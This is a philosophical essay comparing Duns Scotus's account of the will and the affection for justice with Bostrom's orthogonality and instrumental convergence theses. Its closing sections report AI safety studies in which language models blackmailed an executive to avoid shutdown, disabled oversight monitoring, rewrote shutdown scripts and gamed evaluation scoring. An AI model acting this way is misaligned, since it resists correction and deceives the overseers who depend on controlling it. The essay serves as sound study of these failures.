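Some of Williams's best evidence comes from the Paris lecture on the fallen angels, where Scotus says that a free appetite is right because it wills what God wills it to will. Gordon, in *'All is foreseen, and freedom of choice is granted'*, quotes another passage that supports Williams from Book I, distinction 44 of the *Ordinatio*. There Scotus borrows the jurists' distinction between what an agent can do in fact and what it can do under the law. A subject who breaks a just law acts in a disorderly way, because he cannot change the law. But a ruler can replace a law that is right only because he established it, and still act in an orderly way.

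Wolter and Ingham rely on Scotus's remark that whatever God made, he made in accordance with right reason. Ingham also emphasises a passage in which Scotus compares a good act to a beautiful body. The body's beauty is a harmony of its size, shape and colour rather than a single quality, and an act is good when it suits its object, purpose, time, place and manner, as right reason judges them. The woman acts well if she gives the purse to its owner promptly, with the money still inside, because it is his. A person seems able to recognise all this by reason, without first asking what God has commanded.

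In *The Unshredded Scotus* (2003), Wolter replies that Williams cannot account for the role of essential goodness and divine justice in God's choices. Essential goodness is the goodness a thing has because of what it is. If creatures have it, God has something to respond to when he decides how people should treat them. Wolter adds that God's will is creative like an artist's, which he thinks is incompatible with arbitrary choice. Williams tells Marshall that Scotus never describes God's artistry or sense of beauty as a limit on the moral law. He adds that Scotus had plenty of opportunities to qualify his voluntarism and never took them.

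The evidence about divine justice is ambiguous. Lex Christianorum (2011), discussing Wolter's anthology, cites Scotus's descriptions of God as a debtor to his own liberality and as having a most ordered will. These descriptions suggest that God's generosity has standards of its own. But a God who is in debt only to his own generosity owes creatures nothing, which is close to what Williams thinks. Williams compares God to a philosopher whose only obligation is to seek the truth and make it known. If he can do this however he treats his students, he has no duties to them and cannot be unjust to them. Gordon reports that Williams even concludes that God would have an affection for advantage and no affection for justice.

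Gordon tries to reconcile Williams with Wolter. He agrees with Williams that God freely chose his goals for creation, but argues that God pursues them by a consistent method that takes account of what people freely do. This requires a future that is not settled even for God, and Gordon acknowledges that Scotus's early works attribute definite knowledge of the future to God. His proposal therefore partly revises Scotus. It also does not refute Williams's main claim, because God could consistently pursue goals that he was free not to choose.

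Borland and Hillman, in *Scotus and God's Arbitrary Will* (2017), argue that interpreters often confuse two features of the commandments about other people. These commandments are contingent, and they are not universal. A law can be contingent and still universal, as when a country requires every driver to keep left but could have chosen the right. Borland and Hillman also stress that the commandments harmonise with the necessary laws and are themselves natural laws, not divine positive laws, which hold only because God laid them down. The choice of Saturday for worship looks like a positive law, but on their reading the prohibition of theft is a natural law.

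Thomas Ward also criticised the strongly voluntarist reading in his 2019 paper "A Most Mitigated Friar", whose title is an obvious reply to Williams's "The Unmitigated Scotus".

This harmony may have given God a reason to choose these laws, as Williams himself allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It cannot have compelled the choice, or the laws would be necessary. The woman who returns the purse also has a reason, though she could have kept the purse with the same reason in mind, and it would be odd to call her choice arbitrary. So Williams is right that these laws are contingent, but it does not follow that God had no reason to prefer them. He goes too far when he tells Marshall that nothing about God's rationality, God's justice or human nature explains the moral law.

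Kent (2017), reviewing Williams's anthology *Selected Writings on Ethics*, thinks it is misleading to frame this as a dispute about divine commands. Scotus discusses what God wills much more than what God commands, and he holds that God wills many bad actions only in the sense of permitting them. This is a good reason not to call Scotus a divine command theorist. It is a weaker objection to Williams's claim that God's will determines which contingent moral propositions are true, because that claim does not depend on commands.

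### How anyone could know the contingent law

If reason cannot deduce that theft is wrong, people must learn it some other way. Ingham's *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself* attributes to Williams the conclusion that people cannot know moral truths by natural reason alone. That would be a problem for Scotus, because people who have never heard of the Ten Commandments also condemn theft.

Williams answers, in a passage Gordon quotes, that people have an "immediate, non-discursive awareness" that certain actions are right or wrong. The woman would see, without inferring it from anything, that she ought to return the purse. Scotus did think people know some contingent truths immediately, because otherwise they could not know any. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples are a person's awareness of her own acts and of what her senses present, and moral obligations are not obviously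 like either. Williams's suggestion also makes it hard to tell awareness of the moral law from a strong feeling the woman picked up from her parents.

John Hare, who reads Scotus as a divine command theorist, has another answer. According to a summary by Moral Apologetics, he distinguishes knowing that something is obligatory from knowing what makes it obligatory. A driver can know that she has to stop at a red light without knowing who passed the law. Likewise, the woman may know by reason that she ought to return the purse without knowing that God's will obliges her to.

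Hare also distinguishes goodness from obligation. Things are good if they lead people to their end, but there may be several good routes, and God decides which to require. This explains how Scotus can say both that right reason judges whether an act is good and that God's will is the rule for the affections. Borland's dissertation, *The ethics and voluntarism of John Duns Scotus*, proposes something similar. It interprets goodness in Scotus as a thing's completeness, which does not consist in any property of God's will, and limits his voluntarism to the conditions under which certain norms apply.

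Hare expects God's commands to suit human nature. People tend to flourish when they honour their parents and do not steal, but he thinks the commands to do so fit human nature without following from it. A composer can harmonise the same tune in several ways, and a listener can hear that one of them works without being able to deduce that the composer must have chosen it. Similarly, an intellect that understood human nature well might make good guesses about what God requires but could not deduce it.

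These guesses would be reliable only if God tends to require what suits people. Hare's account gives some reason to expect this. But if Williams is right that human nature explains nothing about God's choice, the intellect has no basis for its guesses. Both sides should agree that the intellect cannot *deduce* the law, since Borland and Hillman also accept that the law is contingent.

### Could a person's own good include everyone else's?

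In *Early Modern Scotists and Eudaimonism*, Penner (2019) studies how Scotus's later followers treated the two affections. Penner notes that recent scholars have paid the affections so much attention because many see them as one of Scotus's main departures from Aquinas and from eudaimonism generally.

Eudaimonism can mean several things, however. In his interview with Marshall, Williams distinguishes the psychological claim that people choose everything for the sake of happiness from the ethical claim that what happiness requires determines what is right. Williams thinks Scotus rejected both. On his reading, people can commit adultery or take others' property and still be happy, so the rules against these acts cannot come from what happiness requires.

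A eudaimonist will object that such people are not really happy, and Scotus gives this objection some support. Williams notes that, for Scotus, the ultimate end of human beings is happiness, which consists in perfectly loving God for God's own sake. Nobody can love God perfectly while defying him. Happiness therefore requires keeping the commandments, but only because God has willed them. If he had willed others, happiness would require keeping those instead.

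The eudaimonist can also deny that caring about justice takes a person beyond her own good. Aquinas pointed out that a hand will naturally take a blow to protect the body, because a part depends on the whole it belongs to. Similarly, a citizen who gives up something for her city may be protecting a good she shares. If the woman's own good includes her neighbours' good in this way, returning the purse serves her happiness. Dowd reports that Hare and Matthew Mendham find such an "elastic" self in Aristotle, meaning that a person's own good stretches to include the good of those she loves. They deny that Scotus held this view.

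This reply weakens the contrast between justice and self-interest, but it does not answer Scotus's argument about freedom. Suppose the hypothetical angel's own good included the good of every other creature. It would then behave very generously without any affection for justice. But it still could not hold back from doing whatever its intellect presented as best for itself in this wider sense, so it would deserve no more credit for its generosity than for selfishness.

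Dowd argues that Scotus believed in an elastic self. He finds conclusive evidence in Scotus for two readings that seem incompatible. On the usual reading, the affection for advantage inclines people to want things for their own benefit. On the other, it inclines them to want things for anyone they love, including themselves, and the affection for justice is what makes it possible to love anyone. Dowd thinks both are true. The affection for justice enables a mother to love her daughter for the daughter's own sake, in response to the daughter's real goodness. Because the mother loves her, she comes to see her daughter's good as part of her own. When she wants the rent money for her daughter, she therefore wants it out of the affection for advantage.

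On Dowd's reading, the daughter's good becomes part of the mother's own good because the mother already cares about her. This is still not eudaimonism, because the caring comes first. A eudaimonist might say instead that the mother cares about her daughter because the daughter's good is part of her own.

Dowd's interpretation also helps explain Lucifer's first sin, which was to love himself too much. Neither affection seemed to account for it. But if the affection for justice enables people to love themselves as well as others, it made this sin possible, and Lucifer misused it by loving himself more than his goodness warranted. This is still hard to reconcile with Scotus's claim that no sin comes *from* this affection, unless enabling an act is different from being its source.

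Dowd's account is less convincing for justice between strangers. A man who dislikes a moneylender can still repay him because he owes the money, without coming to see the moneylender's prosperity as part of his own good. It is simpler to say that he cares about paying what he owes than that he loves the moneylender in some minimal way. The affection for justice has to cover this case as well as the mother's love for her daughter.

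### Giving up one's own happiness

It can be hard to tell whether someone acts from love or for their own benefit. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday might do so because he loves her or because he wants to inherit her money. We would learn more by asking whether he would still visit if she lost her fortune.

Hare uses a test of this kind for love of God. According to a summary on Moral Apologetics, he asks whether people should be willing to give up even their own salvation if God required it for the sake of God's glory. Hare thinks they should, though God does not require it. He likens this to Moses, who was willing for God to blot him out of the book of life, and Paul, who was willing to become a curse. Hare thinks the test requires a God who is not bound to save everyone, but the summary doubts this connection.

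The hypothetical angel would fail the test. It could give up one advantage for a greater one, but it could not give up its happiness altogether, because it would have no motive to. A person who could make that sacrifice must be able to love God for some reason other than her own happiness. In *Scotus on Morality and Nature*, Hare traces this idea to Augustine's rule that people should enjoy God and not use him, even though entering into God's love is their greatest happiness. The test shows the difference between enjoying God and using him by supposing that this happiness is no longer available.

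But the test does not prove that anyone has such a motive. Hare says people *should* be willing to give up their salvation, and a psychological eudaimonist can reply that nobody could be. Moses and Paul are some evidence against this reply, though neither had to make the sacrifice. They are also awkward examples, because both wanted to save their people. A eudaimonist who believes in an elastic self can say that they saw their people's good as part of their own and were willing to give up one part of their happiness for another. A better example would be somebody who accepted the loss for God's glory alone.

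Even that example would not convince every eudaimonist. If happiness consists in perfectly loving God for his own sake, someone who gives up her salvation out of love for him seems to keep the most important part of her happiness. Hare can answer with the three kinds of love he finds in Scotus. She would give up union with God and the satisfaction it brings, and keep only a love for God that does not depend on any relation to herself. If the eudaimonist says that this love alone is enough for happiness, then "happiness" no longer means anything the affection for advantage seeks, and Scotus has little reason to object.

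Scotus also has to explain how a person could make this sacrifice, since he thought that nobody can reject happiness or will misery. She could make it without doing either, by willing that God be glorified and refraining from willing her own happiness, while still seeing that happiness would be good to have.

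## Whether Scotus anticipates the orthogonality thesis

Scotus's Lucifer understands what he ought to do and does something else. Seven centuries later, writers on artificial intelligence began to ask whether a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue something terrible or pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that it could and called this claim the orthogonality thesis.

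### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, and an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other. Knowing how intelligent an agent is therefore does not tell us what it wants. In Bostrom's restatement, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A brilliant machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

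"More or less" allows for a few exceptions, none of which excludes a goal because it is wicked. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal counts as a system's own only if it is connected to how the system makes decisions, and this may take some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers expect more from a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would rather face agony on a Tuesday than a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and that is enough for intelligence in Bostrom's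 sense.

The thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice. It also leaves open how common bad goals would be. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a modest version, on which training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the claim about possibility and then move to a claim about likelihood, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than they have shown. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a comparison with Scotus, who was also arguing about what a will *can* do.

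### From intelligence to goodness

Bostrom's thesis conflicts with a hopeful argument about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the human one in almost every field:

1. An agent with enough intelligence will discover what is right.
2. Anyone who clearly judges that something is right will do it.
3. So a superintelligence would act rightly.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found that people infer from a machine's intelligence that it is morally competent and even morally motivated. They worry that this tendency may distort how the public understands AI safety.

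*Against Coercion* (2026) defends a version of the argument. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, an AI could discover them, and that if the AI is also a genuine moral agent, it will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to. But if a genuine moral agent is one that acts on what it sees to be right, the second condition already contains the conclusion.

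Olle Häggström's version states its assumptions more fully. As Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, it assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that we can know them, and that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them (motivational internalism). *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalists think a person could make the judgement and have no such motivation.

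In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Häggström's argument needs both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

Internalism is also weaker than the second premise, because a stronger motivation can override a minimal one. The woman who found the purse may feel some inclination to return it whenever she thinks of the owner, and still spend the money. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a highly intelligent agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override everything else.

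Dung grants a strong form of internalism and argues that it still would not make a superintelligence safe. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine can explain very well why killing is wrong, and then turns everybody into paperclips. A strong internalist will conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it has still killed everybody. This conclusion leaves the second premise intact but casts doubt on the first, because the machine can be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense without ever making the judgement. Bostrom suggests that an agent might reason perfectly about means but lack another faculty needed to understand moral facts fully.

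Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to defining intelligence so narrowly. People who fear superintelligence usually imagine something like human intelligence, but much greater. Human beings can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. If intelligence includes this ability, it is much less obvious that any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal.

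Dung replies that a machine could be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. If its only goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would probably mean fewer paperclips. This is a good answer for a machine with a single final goal, but it is less convincing for humans, who do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives we do not revise, such as those for food and oxygen, or that humans and machines may simply differ.

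Other critics doubt that intelligence can develop without values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation between the two unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, makes the weaker claim that an agent must rank values to pursue any goal, and concedes that the agent's final goal could stay the same. Dung thinks a successful critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain problem-solving abilities. The argument from evolution comes closest to showing this. But an organism can value its own survival without valuing justice, and the way minds evolved on Earth does not determine which minds are possible.

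### Scotus on the two premises

Scotus rejects the second premise. In the first distinction of the *Ordinatio*, he grants that goods, like truths, have an order and should be willed in that order. But he says the will need not follow it. So in his view the will does not decide which good is better, though it can choose the lesser good even when the intellect has ranked the two correctly.

This covers a case that Bostrom can leave open because he defines intelligence as skill at finding means. For Scotus, the intellect also judges which ends are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't apply to Scotus, because he holds that a person can reflect on her goal, correctly conclude that she ought to give it up, and go on pursuing it.

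*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the orthogonality thesis as a premise and argues that AI systems need wisdom as well as intelligence, where wisdom includes asking whether a goal deserves to be pursued. For Scotus, the intellect judges whether a goal deserves to be pursued, but the will still has to act on that judgement. If wisdom is to govern what a system does, as the paper proposes, it would have to combine the intellect's judgement with something like the restraint that Scotus attributes to the affection for justice.

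It is harder to say whether Scotus was an internalist. He thought that every will is inclined to what is right, so anyone who judges that an act is right seems to have some motivation to do it. But this motivation comes from the will, and the hypothetical angel could presumably make the same judgement without feeling any inclination to act on it. If such an angel is possible, the judgement and the motivation are not necessarily linked, and Scotus is closer to the externalists. His Paris lectures fit this reading even better, because there the affection for justice is simply the will's freedom, which need not incline anyone towards what is right.

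Thomas Williams reads Scotus as holding that most of the moral law depends on God's free choice. If he is right, Scotus also limits the first premise, and the comparison with mathematics in *Against Coercion* suits only a few moral truths, such as that God is not to be hated. A superintelligence could then know everything about human nature and still be unable to deduce that killing people is forbidden. On Allan Wolter and Mary Beth Ingham's reading, reason can recognise much more of morality, which makes the first premise easier to defend.

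This limit brings Scotus no closer to Bostrom, however. A machine that kills people only because it has not discovered that killing is wrong may have an excellent final goal, such as doing whatever is right, but need better information. Bostrom's paperclip maker could have complete information and still aim to make paperclips.

### Comparing the two claims

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Scotus with the orthogonality thesis. Kirby and Danks (2024) come closest in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, which names Scotus among the medieval thinkers whose ideas about intellect and will might help to decide who is responsible when a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian. The developers provide the taxi's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and responds, and its "will" seems to select among the responses they left open. The developers are responsible if the taxi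 followed an explicit rule they wrote for crosswalks, but the taxi is responsible if it did something unexpected at an oddly painted crosswalk.

Scotus would not have called the taxi's active power a will. Kirby and Danks themselves say that such systems are essentially deterministic, and a machine can surprise its designers without having the power to do otherwise in the same conditions. Scotus recognised only two kinds of active power, natures and wills (Nielsen 2007, *Part V* of a series on Scotus), so the taxi's must be a nature.

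The same is true of a machine that must make paperclips whenever nothing prevents it. It may plan brilliantly, but planning belongs to the intellect, and Scotus thought that the intellect is a natural power too. His claim that the will can depart from the intellect's judgement therefore does not apply to this machine, which is Bostrom's best-known example. Scotus could certainly have agreed that different natures have different ends, since Aristotelians thought that fire naturally rises and stones naturally fall. But that view was already commonplace, so he would not have anticipated the orthogonality thesis by agreeing with it.

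Bostrom's thesis also does not require any agent to have a choice. Possible machines could have all sorts of goals even if none of them could change its own. Scotus, by contrast, was interested in a single agent's ability to choose between alternatives. The woman with the purse can, at the same moment and with the same judgement in mind, either keep it or return it.

Bostrom expects intelligent agents to keep their final goals. An agent that wants paperclips now has a reason to make sure it still wants them later, because otherwise it will probably make fewer. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. But in such cases the change serves something the agent already wants. The will as Scotus describes it does not need such a reason, because it can refrain from willing even happiness, the thing it is most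 inclined to want.

The two writers also allow for different ranges of goals, and Scotus's range is wide. He wrote that the will "freely assents to any good at all", and there is presumably some good in a paperclip. His opponents pointed out that a sinner can enjoy something he knows is incompatible with God, and Scotus used this point against them. To enjoy a thing in this sense is to love it for its own sake, which is much like having it as a final goal. So a person could in principle make paperclips her final goal while fully aware that she ought not to.

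But Scotus concluded that nobody can will misery as such, whereas Bostrom's thesis does not rule out a machine whose final goal is its own misery. Scotus's wills also all start with the same two inclinations and differ in what they do about them. Bostrom thinks that an artificial mind need not share any of the motives we would expect in an evolved creature, such as concern for food, safety or reputation.

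For Scotus, every will, even Lucifer's, has the affection for justice, so the agent that many people fear, which is very intelligent and has no inclination towards justice, could not have a will in his sense. The hypothetical angel is much closer to that agent, and since Bostrom is concerned only with logical possibility, a coherent fiction would be enough for him. But Scotus could use the angel in his argument without believing that such an angel is possible, just as a mathematician can suppose that there is a largest prime number to see what follows.

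### Costa's Thomist argument

Gonçalo Costa, who writes a blog called *The Respectable Thomist*, thinks that the fear of hostile AI comes from voluntarism. His essay *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind* begins with films such as *The Terminator*, in which an intelligent machine turns against humanity. Costa wonders why intelligence alone should make a machine want to do this. He concludes that screenwriters have given it a modern, "sovereign and blind" will. This will decides what it wants before any reasoning takes place, and the intellect then calculates how to get it. Costa traces this idea of the will from the decline of scholasticism in the late Middle Ages to Descartes, Hobbes and Nietzsche.

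He counters this with Aquinas's view that the will follows the intellect's judgement unless passion dominates. On this view, a truly intelligent machine would never exterminate humanity, because it would see that doing so is evil, as a healthy human being can see without argument. Costa does not think anyone could build such a machine, because he believes matter cannot acquire an intellectual soul.

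He never names Scotus, and the will he describes is not the one in Scotus's texts. Costa quotes the scholastic saying that nobody wants what they do not already know, a principle Scotus used in his own arguments. Scotus also thought that the intellect judges ends before the will chooses, so it does more than find means to the will's ends. *Duns Escoto y la voluntad* argues that people who read Scotus as a voluntarist tend to overlook this role. A will can be free to depart from a judgement without being blind, just as a corrupt judge who listens to all the evidence and then finds in favour of his friend knows what he is doing. Scotus's will is better described as "sovereign" than "blind", since it makes the final decision.

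Costa's diagnosis does not fit the orthogonality thesis either, because Bostrom does not rely on a theory of free will. People could build a machine with a fixed goal whose behavior was as determined as a clock's. The goal would come from its makers or its training, and the machine would not have to decree anything.

Costa's view of the intellect is better supported, because his "calculating engine" is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. But Bostrom does not claim that human reason can only calculate, and he leaves open whether there are moral facts that a fully rational agent would understand and act on. Costa says that those who reject his conclusion seem to imply that Hitler's conclusions were rational, but this confuses two meanings of "rational". A historian can say that someone planned a crime intelligently without thinking that he had good reason to commit it.

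Costa could insist that a machine which only calculates is not intelligent. He already says that "Artificial Stupidity" would be a better name for today's language models. But then his argument is no reason to feel reassured about the machines that people can build. If they cannot grasp moral truths, those truths will not restrain them, and they might still be powerful enough to do great harm.

Aquinas also supports Costa's position less than Costa suggests. He believed that Lucifer sinned despite having a far better intellect than any human, so even for Aquinas a superior intellect does not guarantee good conduct. Costa could answer that Lucifer failed to consider the rule that should have guided him, but a superintelligent machine might fail to consider it too.

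### What remains of the anticipation

Scotus does not deserve all the credit for separating intelligence from goodness, because Aquinas's account of Lucifer also separates them. Every theologian who believed that the highest angel fell had to deny that greater intelligence always brings goodness, so medieval Christians generally rejected the conclusion of the argument from intelligence to goodness long before anyone applied it to machines.

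Scotus's contribution was to reject the second premise without attributing sin to a lapse in the sinner's thinking. He held that Lucifer could sin with the rule clearly in mind, whereas Aquinas held that Lucifer overlooked it.

On this view, two angels with equally good intellects could make the same judgement about what they ought to do, and if each is free to act on it or not, one could act on it while the other does not. The quality of their intellects, including their moral understanding, would not determine whether they pursued what was right. This has the same form as Bostrom's thesis and is stronger in one respect, because Bostrom does not claim that moral understanding can be combined with any goal. But it covers only agents that have both affections, and it does not show that they could have almost any final goal.

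Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who held that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom says that his thesis does not depend on Hume's theory, but that theory is a closer precedent than Scotus's. It does not require an agent to have an inclination to justice or the power to will otherwise, so it could apply to a machine that cannot help wanting paperclips.

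## Whether an agent without the affection for justice is a model of self-serving AI

The hypothetical angel, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, has a fixed final goal, but the angel's goal is its own happiness. An AI system designed the same way would be very good at planning. It would have to pursue the greatest advantage it could see, without restraint, and would deserve no blame.

Kirby and Danks do not discuss the two affections, and nobody else seems to have applied them to AI, so the comparison has to start from how the angel would choose.

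### Penalties and motives

Suppose the hypothetical angel, instead of the woman, finds the purse. Keeping it is worth 10 to the angel, and returning it is worth 7 because the owner pays a reward. These numbers measure only the angel's own advantage. The angel understands that keeping the purse would be unjust, but it keeps the purse because 10 is more than 7.

Now suppose that anyone who keeps lost property faces a penalty worth 5. Keeping the purse is then worth only 10 − 5 = 5, so the angel returns it. The angel has the same motive as before, but the penalty has changed which option serves that motive. Someone who saw only the return might wrongly think the angel had become honest.

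The penalty works less well if it is uncertain. If the angel puts the chance of getting caught at *p*, keeping the purse is worth 10 − 5*p*, which is more than 7 whenever *p* is below 0.6. A larger penalty lowers this threshold. With a penalty of 50, the angel returns the purse unless the chance of getting caught is below 6 per cent. But however large the penalty, the angel would give up anything less than 3 to be certain of not getting caught, because it would then gain 10 instead of 7. The better its intellect, the more likely it is to find a way to do this while giving up less than 3.

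An added motive does not have this weakness. Suppose the angel also comes to care about justice for its own sake, and this raises the value it places on returning the purse by 4, to 11. The angel then returns the purse even if there is no penalty and nobody is watching. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a human example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

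However, this added motive is still not the affection for justice as Scotus describes it. If the purse held more money and keeping it were worth 12, the angel would keep it, because even with two motives it would have to do whatever had the highest total value. On Scotus's account, the woman can see exactly how much the money would benefit her and still hold back, and no such total determines whether she will.

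### Survival as a means

A man who robs a shop to pay for his daughter's operation may fight hard to stay out of prison, but this does not show that he puts himself first, since he could not pay for the operation from a cell. Much of the worry about AI rests on similar reasoning, which Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces to Steve Omohundro. In 2008 Omohundro argued that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and stay switched on. Even a chess program whose only goal was to win would have a reason to stay switched on until the game ended.

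Bostrom restated this as the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

If the thesis is right, "self-serving" is a misleading description of such a machine, which is more like a fanatic than an egoist. The hypothetical angel wants its own happiness for its own sake and could never give it up. The paperclip maker wants to survive only so that it can make more paperclips, and it would melt itself down if that added more to the total.

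It is better to say that the two affections leave out the paperclip maker than to stretch the word "advantage" to cover it. Dowd writes that Anselm's affections largely correspond to egoistic motivation and moral motivation, and a desire for paperclips is neither. Scotus thought that every nature tends towards its own perfection, and perhaps making paperclips is the perfection of a paperclip maker. But if that counts as its advantage, then every agent with a goal serves itself by definition, and the word no longer distinguishes selfish agents from unselfish ones.

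Philosophers also disagree about how far instrumental convergence holds. Thorstad objects that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, as in the bank robbery example. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. An agent may also seek some power without seeking enough to harm anybody, just as very few of the people who want to be paid also want to rule the world.

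In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the case for convergence mathematically. Suppose a program can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can move between several states. If we know nothing about which states it values, the one it values most is more likely to be in the room, because the room contains more states. In this sense, staying switched on is better for most goals.

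Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a place that a program can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same argument implies that most programs would choose to go there rather than do anything else. But a sensible program would presumably treat one way of counting sheep as much like another. If so, we cannot predict what a program will do by counting the states it could reach.

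*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more specific doubt from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He found that agents with randomly selected desires would tend to preserve those desires and keep their options open, but he did not find a similar tendency towards self-preservation. He concluded that we should not give better than even odds that such an agent would promote its own survival.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a limited version of the thesis. If one option clearly gives an agent more power than another, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But many options cannot be ranked by power. An agent content with most outcomes wants the power to prevent the few it hates, while a hard-to-please agent wants the power to bring about the few it likes. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of almost complete power, since such power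 would let it bring about nearly any outcome it wanted.

This debate matters a great deal for how dangerous a machine with an arbitrary goal would be, but neither position makes the machine more like the angel. The machine pursues its survival as a means to its goal if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, and may not pursue it at all if Gallow is right.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known test of whether AI systems protect themselves. As Chin describes it, the researchers tested 16 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They gave each model an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's e-mail. In one scenario, the model read e-mails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers deliberately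 removed the less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal.

Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Chin reports that most of the 16 used blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some tests. Telling them not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this less common but did not stop it. According to *Teaching Claude why*, a later Anthropic post about its own models, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

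The models resemble the hypothetical angel in what they did, but less closely in the reasons they gave. They planned well, faced a threat to their own existence, and did something wrong to remove it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account of the same work, includes an example from a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and called it an ethical grey area. It went ahead because being shut down would permanently end its ability to serve American interests. It gave no other reason for wanting to survive.

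Chin concludes that behaviour like this follows from the goal and the situation and doesn't require a survival instinct. He finds some support in tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. When OpenAI's o1 model had a strongly worded goal and found messages about its imminent replacement, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of tests. Without the strong wording, the rate fell below 1 per cent.

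Another set of tests fits the idea of self-preservation better. Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Models also resisted more when told that they would never run again. They might have been trying to survive, or only to finish the problems, which they could not do if they never ran again. Palisade suggests that training may have taught models to work around obstacles by rewarding them for correct answers.

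Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail because Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and so didn't teach Claude how to behave when acting on its own. On their account, Claude fell back on the text it was first trained on, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI, and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. This explanation has little to do with goals of any kind. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

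They also trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was about the blackmail scenario, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This supports their explanation, although the training may also have changed the model's priorities. If they are right, some of these models were acting out a self-serving character rather than pursuing a settled aim of serving themselves.

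Evidence from outside such simulations does not support the egoist model either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident put great effort into making an evaluation's scoring system accept their cheating. That aim has more to do with the test than with the agents' own welfare.

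### Doing what one has judged wrong

Thorstad thinks language models are less likely than older AI systems to pursue a badly chosen goal regardless of the consequences, because they understand morality fairly well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

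This shows that the model can judge the case correctly when asked, but not that it would act on that judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether models act on their judgements. It asks a model, as an observer, which action in a situation would be wrong, then puts the same model in a matching situation as the agent and records what it does. A mismatch means that the model has acted against its own judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that the gap between moral judgement and conduct widens sharply when models act autonomously. Models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when their goals conflict or somebody pressures them.

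These models do what they have judged to be wrong. Lucifer did much the same, and so would the hypothetical angel, because it can recognise an injustice and commit it for its own advantage. The blackmailing model's reasoning is closer to the angel's. The model noticed the moral problem, decided that the stakes were too high to let that stop it, and acted. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that it finally judged against blackmail. To be like Lucifer, it would have to judge that it should hold back, be able to hold back, and go ahead anyway.

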